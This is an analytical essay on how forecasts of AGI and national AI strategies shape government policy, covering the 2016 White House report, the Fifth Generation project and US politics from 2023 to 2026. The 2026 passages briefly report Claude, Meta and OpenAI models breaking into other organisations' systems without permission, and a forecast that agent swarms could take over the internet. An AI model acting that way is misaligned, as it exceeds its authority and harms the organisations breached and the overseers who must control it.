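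Many at the Capitol meeting in 2025 were sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI. They also warned against describing competition with China as a symmetric race, because China was focusing more on spreading AI through existing industries, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Pentagon's steering committee on AI futures, which Congress wrote into law that December, was far more modest than a Manhattan Project.

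### Do forecasts change minds?

A small experiment in 2025 suggests that discussing forecasts changes few minds. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They were asked to suppose that the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold would be built in the United States by 2035, and to estimate the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it. The organisers showed them the share of 35 earlier innovations that the government had led, which ranged from 23 percent for past AI developments to 78 percent for megaprojects. The participants gave their estimates, discussed them, then estimated again.

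The final average was 34 percent, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28. The organisers report that discussion mostly did not move participants far from where they started. Initial estimates accounted for 90 percent of the variation in final ones (*R*² = 0.9), but this mainly means that participants kept their places relative to one another. *R*² would have been 1 even if everyone had raised their estimate by ten points.

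Eleven specialists who already had opinions are a poor guide to how a minister new to the subject would react. But the much longer Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a similar result. Sarma and colleagues recount that superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate. New evidence seems to change forecasts more than argument does. The dates in the survey by Grace and colleagues moved sharply within a year, and a single METR report led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast within days. If officials respond as forecasters do, a demonstration of a new model will affect them more than another report about timelines.

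There appears to be no published survey of national legislators or senior civil servants on when they expect AGI. The nearest is a survey of local American officials by Sophia Hatz and colleagues in 2022 and 2023. It covered the likely effects of AI and how to regulate it, and many respondents said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. A short anonymous survey of national officials, repeated each year with a fixed definition of AGI, would be cheap and would replace much of the guesswork based on speeches and budgets.

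### Who pays for the forecasts

Much of the money for forecasters outside the AI companies comes from donors who worry about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, paid for the Capitol meeting and the report on it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, sponsored Cotra's compute model and has supported the Horizon fellowships. It also gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work that included AI and biosecurity, which led critics to ask whether one donor's fears had gained too much influence in Washington.

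The think tanks reply that donors don't control what they write. RAND's researchers say they began the AGI review on their own initiative, using operating income and philanthropic gifts, and that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the views in its report to the authors alone. These assurances are plausible. Sarma and colleagues endorse no date, and they thank both Kokotajlo and Narayanan, who disagree about a great deal, for their comments. But the assurances cover only interference with a study once it exists. A donor who worries about AGI can still influence the debate by paying for more people to study it.

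Funding from AI companies raises a more serious problem. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability developed by Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for the test didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced its new model's score. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open.

A forecaster's own cause can also bias a forecast. The AI Futures Project is funded by donations and grants, and Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in frontier development in the same post that moves their AGI forecast earlier. Kapoor and colleagues set out their views while announcing an organisation built around those views. Both groups would find it awkward to change their minds. In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date even though his group was best known for a scenario with 2027 in its name, which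 counts in his favour.

### When a forecast alters the outcome

Forecasts can bring AGI closer by attracting money and talent. Suppose AGI would arrive in year *T* if nobody made forecasts, influential people predict year *F*, and the resulting investment closes a fraction *k* of the gap. AGI then arrives in

*A* = *T* − *k*(*T* − *F*).

Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 if nobody forecast it, but forecasters predict 2030, and their prediction brings the date forward by 30% of the difference. AGI then arrives in 2037, and the forecast appears to have been wrong by seven years rather than ten. If forecasts removed nearly all of the difference, almost any predicted date would turn out to be about right because people had predicted it, as partly happened with Moore's Law. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is for AGI, but money does follow forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI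 researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He then founded an investment fund based on his view of AI's future, and by mid-2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion.

A warning can also be self-defeating, which makes *k* negative. If a frightening forecast persuades governments to slow development, AGI arrives later and the forecast looks wrong because governments acted on it. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has avoided this by forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. This makes its dates easier to interpret, but officials who want to know what will happen have to add their own estimate of any slowdown.

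Forecasts are more dangerous when they influence policy through rivalry between countries. The organisers of the 2025 workshop warned that overconfident claims about an imminent US government project could lead other countries to start their own and set off an arms race. Two days after Lifland and colleagues published their update, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive in 2027. A Chinese official could take that forecast as a reason to speed up, even though Lifland and colleagues wanted American developers to slow down.

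## What national AI strategies say about timing

A national AI strategy is a public document in which a government sets out what it wants from AI and how it intends to get it. Ministers use it to direct agencies that would otherwise set their own priorities, and to justify spending to finance ministries and parliaments. They also hope it will attract investors and persuade rivals to take the country seriously. None of these uses requires a forecast of AGI, and most strategies don't contain one.

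A date in a national AI strategy is usually a target, the year by which officials want something to happen. Whether they meet it does not by itself show whether they understood where the technology was going.

### Four questions to ask

A few questions draw out most of what a strategy can reveal about its writers' timeline:

- Does it name AGI or something similar, and define it?
- Does it give a date, and is that date a forecast or a target?
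- Does it attach money to the date?
- Does it set a trigger for revising the plan?

A government commits itself to little by mentioning AGI in a strategy, so its spending is better evidence of what it believes, especially when the money arrives in time to matter. If a ministry forecasts AGI for 2028 but funds a computing centre that opens in 2031, its budget fits a later timeline than its text. A trigger, meaning a stated condition for revising the policy, shows that officials have considered what would change their minds. No major government appears to have published a strategy that names AGI, dates it, funds a response in time and sets a trigger.

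### Reading the 2016 White House report

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) under President Obama. The report handles questions of timing unusually well. The CIA, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sat on the subcommittee that drafted it, and it may be the closest they have come to publicly endorsing a date for AGI.

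The report defines AGI, which it also calls General AI, as a future system at least as intelligent as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks".

The council also wrote that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", a view it attributed to a consensus of private-sector experts and shared. The covering letter called machines of broadly human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. But a footnote gave the range of expert opinion as "from 2030 to centuries from now". The early end was only 14 years away, so the experts didn't all agree on "at least decades".

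The report's own evidence also sits badly with "very unlikely". It cites a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2022 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. A straight line between those points gives, for 2036,

10 + 40 × (2036 − 2022) / (2040 − 2022) ≈ 41 percent.

On the scale US intelligence agencies use, 41 percent is "unlikely", while "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent. The council had some reason to discount the survey, because many respondents came from conferences devoted to AGI. But the median dates given by the most-cited AI researchers in the sample, 2024 and 2050, still imply about 28 percent.

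The council distrusted such predictions because of their record. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. The council also cited a review finding that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. This record is a good argument for wide uncertainty, but it also gives as much reason to doubt a confident forecast of "very unlikely" as one of "soon".

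No funding depended on the forecast date. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council wanted more, mainly to promote economic growth. It argued that worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not those worries were justified. If so, an error in the forecast would have done little harm. The argument is weaker for preparations that take decades, such as training specialists or negotiating treaties.

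The council came closest to setting a trigger for action when it asked researchers how officials could tell that General AI was approaching. The researchers suggested three kinds of milestone: success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person; a single method that does the work of several; and solutions to specific technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. Language models had arguably reached the last two by 2023, while the robot has proved harder. The council told its subcommittee to report regularly to senior officials on milestones, and asked companies to warn the government when one was near. But it didn't specify what anyone should do when told that a milestone had been reached.

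### Later American plans

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and the commission published its final report in March 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, wrote that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "must be AI-ready" by 2025. This was a deadline for adopting AI and did not imply a forecast of how capable AI would be by then. They also asked for $40 billion for federal AI research, which they called a "modest down payment".

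In a January 2021 draft of its report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) described breakthroughs towards more general AI as "decades away and in no way guaranteed". Two pages earlier, it had noted that few people five years before would have predicted machines that wrote almost like humans. The commission kept that observation in the final report, in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, where it also admitted that "forecasting the future of AI is difficult". Its chair, Eric Schmidt, and vice chair, Robert Work, justified acting despite this uncertainty by quoting Henry Kissinger, who thought that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least.

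Companies that stood to gain from more federal spending on AI were well represented on the commission. According to VentureBeat, its members included the chief executive of Oracle, the incoming chief executive of Amazon and senior AI figures from Microsoft and Google. The Microsoft and Google members abstained from two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest.

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) expects AI to have large effects but doesn't say when. In a statement at the front of the plan, President Trump wrote that new technologies could "reshape the global balance of power". The plan doesn't mention AGI, and it describes "limited and slow adoption" as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. Its deadlines are for the government's own work. The law firm Katten counted more than 90 federal actions, which the administration meant to take "in the coming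 weeks and months".

Two of those actions would help officials form a timeline. The plan tells agencies to gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and it tells a new research hub in the Labor Department to prepare for a range of possible effects on work. The second instruction suggests that the plan doesn't assume a single future, at least for jobs. But the plan also asks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how fast rival security services are adopting AI. A country could lead in adoption for years and still be surprised by a breakthrough in a foreign laboratory.

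### Europe and Asia

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) links funding to its forecast that the next generation of frontier models will bring a leap towards AGI. The Commission argued that Europe needed "gigafactories", computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and hoped to "mobilise" 20 billion euros for up to five of them. That total is not all public spending, since it includes private money that public guarantees might attract.

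The gigafactory schedule does not match the forecast. A new generation of models takes about a year to arrive, and the Commission planned to open its formal call for gigafactories eight months after publishing the plan, with construction still to follow. *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*, in The Brussels Times, reports that in April 2026, a year after publication, the Commission had 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites. The Commission's anniversary statement, carried in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, still described the gigafactories as "coming soon". The smaller "AI factories", attached to existing supercomputers, had grown from 13 to 19. The forecast didn't change the pace of the work, though officials may have believed it and been unable to move faster because EU funding passes through many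 bodies.

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) nevertheless quote the plan in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, alongside von der Leyen's "already next year", as evidence that governments increasingly assume AGI may come soon. Her forecast, borrowed from company executives, was being cited as a sign of official opinion within seven months of her speech. Negele and colleagues reviewed the forecasts themselves and estimated a plausible window of 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier. They found European strategies too fragmented for that prospect and urged the Commission's president to order a report on preparing for AGI.

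Conditional forecasts are rarer in national AI strategies, but Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan contains one. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan for the government in January 2025, expected AI to be a "dominant factor" in economic performance and national security by 2029 if progress continued at the rate of the previous five years. The forecast is about AI's effects, so it doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. He also recommended making the country's public computing resource for AI research at least 20 times larger by 2030, and the government later set aside about £1 billion for it.

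| Document | Year | What it offers on timing | Kind of date | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, National Science and Technology Council | 2016 | General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades" | Forecast | None tied to the date |
| United States, Schmidt and Work for the NSCAI | 2021 | Defence and intelligence "must be AI-ready" by 2025 | Target | $40 billion requested for research |
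| United States, *2025 AI Action Plan* | 2025 | "Limited and slow adoption" is the bottleneck | None for AI's abilities | No overall sum |
| European Union, European Commission | 2025 | Next models "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence" | Forecast without a year | €20 billion to be mobilised |
| Britain, AI Opportunities Action Plan | 2025 | AI a "dominant factor" by 2029 if progress continues; 20 times more public research computing by 2030 | Conditional forecast; target | About £1 billion for computing |
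| South Korea, national AI strategy | 2024 | One of the top three AI powers by 2027 | Target | 10.1 trillion won for AI in the 2026 budget |
| United Arab Emirates, AI strategy for 2031 | 2019 | A world leader in AI by 2031 | Target | Hoped-for gains of up to 335 billion dirhams |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | 2024 | At least 10,000 AI chips for shared use, in a five-year programme | Target | About 104 billion rupees |
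| China, national AI plan | 2017 | World leadership in AI by 2030 | Target | No overall sum |

Governments chose many of the target dates in national AI strategies to fit round numbers, five-year programmes or anniversaries, rather than expectations about the technology. The United Arab Emirates' target year, 2031, is the sixtieth anniversary of the country's founding.

A government's targets can still be weak evidence of what it believes. South Korea's goal of ranking third in AI makes sense if AI is an industry like shipbuilding or memory chips, in which the third-largest producer does very well. A government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others would have little reason to aim for third. But South Korea, with 52 million people, may have chosen third simply because first is out of reach.

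### Are strategies just publicity?

Ministers launch AI strategies at press conferences, and their staff choose words for effect, so the wording may not show what a government believes. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) criticises the 2016 report for comparing the promise of AI to the impact of mobile computing. Hibbard, a computer scientist, suspected that the report's authors knew this was too modest and wrote it "to avoid alarming the public", though he offered no evidence of their private views. A public document can understate a belief as easily as exaggerate it, and a foreign analyst who corrects only for boasting will miss the understatement.

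Strategies do affect budgets, though loosely. South Korea changed presidents in 2025, but the new government kept the aim of joining the top three in AI and more than tripled AI spending in its next budget. In the United States, Schmidt and Work's commission asked for perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip-making, and in 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the industry. The commission deserves little of the credit, because Congress was already working on the idea and a worldwide chip shortage had given lawmakers a reason to support it.

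Rivals also read strategies closely. The American think tank New America published a full English translation of China's 2017 plan 12 days after its official date, and the NSCAI's draft cites that translation. Schmidt and Work then told Congress that they took "seriously China's ambition to surpass the United States" within a decade. Even a strategy written only for show can change what other countries do, as Japan demonstrated in the 1980s.

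### Japan's Fifth Generation and its rivals

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign computer scientists to Tokyo and presented a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The fifth would reason from stored knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate between languages. The ministry opened a research institute for the project in April 1982. The engineer Kazuhiro Fuchi led it, and Japan's big electronics companies lent it researchers.

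Fuchi's team bet on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer deduces the answers. They measured speed in logical inferences per second, each roughly one step of deduction. Computers of the time performed perhaps 10,000 to 100,000. The team's target was 100 million to 1 billion, which they hoped to reach by running many processors at once.

Foreign observers estimated the budget at about $850 million, assuming that companies would match the government's money. Japan had recently overtaken Western producers in memory chips and was taking customers from American carmakers, so the plan looked credible. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan might take over the most important industry of the future.

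Britain responded first. Its government appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, which reported in September 1982, less than a year after the Tokyo conference. The resulting Alvey programme began in 1983 with £350 million for five years, £200 million of it from the government and the rest from industry. It paid companies and universities to work together on chips, software, knowledge-based systems and ways for people to use computers.

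In the United States, rival computer companies formed a joint research consortium, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law to reduce the legal risk of such ventures. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983 and expected to spend $600 million in the first five years. DARPA promised three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle manager for the navy.

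Japan's plan was only one cause. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of the American programme describes DARPA managers who had their own technical ambitions and used the Japanese threat to sell them to Congress. British computer scientists likewise wanted more money before Japan announced its plan. A rival's strategy often has the most influence when people use it to argue for what they already want to build.

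The responses produced some benefits but missed their main aims. Alvey got British companies and universities used to working together but did not reverse the decline of the country's computer industry. DARPA's funding advanced parallel computing and speech recognition, but the military systems fell well short of what was promised, and the agency cut its AI spending sharply in 1987.

By 1992 the Japanese project had trained a generation of researchers and built machines with hundreds of processors that exceeded 100 million inferences per second, the lower end of its target. But the machines couldn't hold a conversation or translate reliably, and hardly anyone wanted to buy them because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap. That year the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The Japanese government had spent about 57 billion yen by the time the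 work ended, roughly $300 million to $400 million at the exchange rates of the period and less than half the figure that had alarmed its rivals. The British and American governments had committed their own money within two years of the project's announcement, but its results weren't clear until ten years after it.

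## How expectations changed in Washington from 2023 to 2026

Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration published a date for AGI, and American strategy documents say little about when it will arrive. White House officials' statements and actions as models improved are a better guide to what they expected. Between 2023 and 2026, the White House went from quiet preparation to open scepticism, then to alarm about one company's model, and then to a voluntary safety agreement with six companies.

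### Building for the next team

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to share their safety test results with the government. No known model had used that many, so officials were writing rules for systems they expected later. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that told agencies to adopt frontier models faster, protect American laboratories from foreign spies and speed up construction of data centres and power supplies. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said at the time that experts disagreed about how fast AI would advance and that the country had to be ready for the whole range.

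Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, was more definite after he left office. In March 2025 he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming", though it would not arrive while the administration was in office. He thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. He based his argument on the progress of commercial models, which the government had neither built nor paid for.

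This is one adviser's account, given when he no longer had to use it to justify a budget or a law. The memorandum is consistent with his date, but it would also have made sense for a government that expected AGI in 2040, because power plants and secure laboratories are useful either way. Biden's limits on chip exports to China are somewhat better evidence that the government expected AGI soon, since they immediately reduced American companies' sales in exchange for a later advantage.

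Klein was frustrated that policy conversations could start from the premise that AGI was two or three years away and still produce so little idea of what to do about it. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a lot when it came, but thought Klein was far too certain that it was imminent.

### Sacks's case against a rapid takeoff

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes a common view among Trump officials that people had dramatically overstated the dangers of AI. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The officials still thought AI was important, and in the Paris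 speech Vance called it a transformative industry that was just taking off.

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, gave the fullest argument for this view in August 2025. In a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that the leading models scored about the same on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He described this as the opposite of a "rapid takeoff", in which a leading model improves itself, pulls away from its rivals and quickly becomes superintelligent. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he called the situation "Goldilocks", with five major American companies competing hard, but added that it could change.

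Sacks had good evidence that no company was running away with the technology in 2025. It was much weaker evidence about 2027, the year in which the scenario AI 2027 placed its takeoff. Suppose an official had given a 2027 takeoff a 30 percent chance, and thought that if one was coming there was a 5 percent chance of seeing it begin by August 2025. Seeing nothing by then should have lowered the estimate only to

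(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7) ≈ 29 percent.

Close competition is also compatible with fast progress, because five companies can approach a dangerous ability side by side.

The administration acted in ways consistent with Sacks's view. It wrote an action plan centred on faster adoption, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute and pressed Republican state lawmakers to weaken or drop AI safety bills. Sacks argued for looser controls on chip sales to China. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he was still warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race.

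### The alarm over Mythos

That spring Anthropic gave a small number of companies a preview of Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) reports second-hand that the preview set off days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials. Platformer reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120, while the National Security Agency was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products.

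In a separate dispute, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic was challenging this in court. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) describes a meeting on 17 April between Dario Amodei and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined. Some officials were now trying to remove Anthropic's models from government while others were trying to spread them.

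The change is visible in Trump's order of 2 June on pre-release testing, which covers models according to their cyber abilities and doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or any future date (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as a turn towards caution. But officials could have supported both because of what Mythos could already do, without changing their minds about when AGI would arrive.

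### Two models under export control

Ten days after Trump signed that order, which ruled out mandatory licensing, the government used another law to impose something close to it.

Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5, to the public on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around its safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback. By Friday morning Bessent, Wiles and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were meeting about it. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then imposed export controls, and Anthropic took down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

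Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos on 26 June. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reports that the government had lifted the controls on both models by 1 July, after Anthropic added safeguards. It also quotes a specialist who dismissed Anthropic's warnings about its own models as hype.

Other security experts doubted that Fable was unusually dangerous. In The Atlantic's *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, Alex Stamos, a corporate security chief, said other models could already find the kind of vulnerabilities at issue. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar cyber abilities and faced no controls. Fortune (2026) attributed the clash to Anthropic's refusal to court Trump as its rivals had.

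If danger alone had driven the decision, officials should have treated equally capable models alike. They could reply that they had a specific report about Fable and none about GPT-5.5. The government did little to clarify its reasons. The Al Habtoor Research Centre points out that in his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on risks he didn't name. The episode showed that the administration was willing to take a leading American model off the market within days, which would have been hard to predict from its statements in 2025.

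### Amodei's call and Trump's answer

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published a long essay asking the industry to slow down. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he forecast that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. That would be between March and September 2027.

Amodei argued that developers should stop competing for technical supremacy and work on safety before going further. He thought one company acting alone would not be enough, so he wanted common standards among democratic governments and negotiations with authoritarian ones, including China. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators internal access. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, because competition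 law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled support. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of AI development. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips all these companies want, dismissed the risks as overblown.

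Trump refused, telling reporters in Ireland on 13 September that "whoever wins with AI wins." He said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen. The next day he wrote online that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump did not dispute Amodei's dates or offer his own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he said later that month that AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. By that standard he, like Amodei, expects AI to be transformative. They disagree mainly about whether people can keep it under control.

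### Regulatory capture, liability and the case for slowing together

Sacks, who had left his White House post earlier in the year, replied that the call looked like regulatory capture. Established companies can afford expensive rules that would hold back newer ones. A month earlier he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't show that new companies could compete under a given rule.

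The request for an antitrust waiver lends some support to Sacks's charge, since companies that wanted to form a cartel would also ask for one. The terms would help show whether that was the aim. Companies forming a cartel would have no reason to give outside evaluators access to their laboratories, and a rule that applied only to the largest developers would do little harm to start-ups.

Sacks also wrote that companies worried about their unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei answers that a company that stops alone gives up its lead while its rivals carry on, so the world is hardly safer. This argument is weaker the further ahead the company is, because a laboratory with a lead of several months could pause for part of that time and still be first.

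Finally, Sacks argued that the motive was not purely altruistic, because the companies would face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He may well be right, but a company has reason to fear such claims only if it thinks such an attack is plausible, so by making this argument Sacks conceded much of Amodei's warning.

Support from rivals is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that is behind gains when the leaders slow down, whether or not the danger is real. Anthropic's own position is harder to explain by self-interest, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a slowdown would threaten the growth investors would be paying for. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this adds little evidence because companies list a wide range of risks in a prospectus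 to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Where officials sit

The Atlantic reported in September that Trump's cabinet had split over AI. According to Raw Story's summary, *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), Wiles and Bessent seemed open to regulation, Lutnick wanted Washington not to interfere, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut ties with Anthropic.

Political scientists have a standard explanation for such splits, which Graham Allison developed in his 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. In this account, a government's policy results from bargaining among officials, and "where you stand depends on where you sit". Officials' departments determine who brings them bad news, which losses they will be blamed for, and which legal powers they can use.

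Bessent fits the theory best, because the Treasury looks after the financial system and he worried about what Mythos could do to it. Banks and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him, and he was the contact when Amazon raised its concerns about Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Hegseth's quarrel was about whether a supplier could limit how the military used its product, which is a natural concern for a defence secretary and unrelated to timelines.

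Lutnick's case is more surprising, because he reportedly wanted government to stay out of the way, yet he signed its most forceful intervention. His role as Commerce Secretary explains this better than his opinions do, since his department administers export controls and the United States had no AI safety law to use instead. Axios reports that the episode improved his standing in the White House, where he had reportedly been out of favour.

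If officials' alarm about AI followed from their department's view of the world, Cairncross, the national cyber director, should have been the most alarmed. Yet Bessent and his allies thought he lacked urgency, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a turf clash between the two men while the June order was running late. Officials defend their territory as well as their department's view of the world, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which they are doing.

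Sacks shows another limit. He held his opinions before he took office and kept them after he left, so the president chose those opinions by appointing him. Wiles coordinated AI policy for eight months. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "then" chief of staff and describes the gap that staff upheavals left. A foreign government that had studied Wiles to learn what the White House believed would have had to start again once she left.

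None of these reports gives the year in which any cabinet member expects AGI. They record who wanted rules and who didn't, but an official can want rules because they fear a cyberattack next month, not because they think AGI is near.

### The accord and the task force

On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, it asks for four layers of control:

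- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the rest

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, though it leaves open the possibility that laws will eventually make sense. Amodei called it "a start", and Sacks credited Trump's leadership for companies "accepting responsibility". Trump signed the order renaming AI across the federal government the same day.

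On 4 October Trump named a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October and told laboratories to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

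On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

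Clayton's role gives the head of the intelligence agencies a direct part in frontier model policy. But the deadlines cover auditors and controls, and none requires an estimate of how fast AI will advance.

### What explains September

Trump's move from "hoax" to accord in 15 days has at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | What fits | What fits badly | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
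| Officials came to expect powerful AI sooner | Amodei's dated warning came 17 days before the accord | Trump dismissed the warning, and the accord contains no forecast | A briefing, intelligence estimate or budget request built on an earlier date |
| Models had broken into outside systems | The accord asks companies to prevent exactly this | Companies had disclosed several cases before the "hoax" posts | Whether demands on companies rise and fall with incidents |
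| Voters were worried before the midterms | The election was five weeks away | The task force set its deadlines a month after the vote | Polling shown to the president, and whether pressure fades in 2027 |
| Companies wanted mild terms | The pledges are voluntary | The companies disagreed about whether they wanted rules at all | Drafts of the accord with each company's changes |
| Rivalry with China | Trump cited it when he refused to slow down | It explains the refusal better than the accord | Whether Washington offers stricter terms if Beijing matches them |

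The cyber incidents best explain the accord's contents. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

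Company pressure probably explains why the terms are mild. In June, the final order had already called for much shorter early access than a draft had, which Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents as a concession to business. The election may explain the timing, since Garekar describes growing pressure on politicians as public feeling about AI and data centres soured. But the December deadlines suggest that votes were not the only motive.

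Rivalry with China is the hardest factor to test, partly because Trump had not said by August what he wanted from talks with Beijing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The change was also smaller than it looks, because Trump could sign the accord without changing his beliefs about AI. Sacks had argued on 13 September that companies could behave responsibly without new rules, and the accord calls for them to do that. The larger change had come in the spring, when officials who had dismissed years of predictions changed their minds because of a working model.

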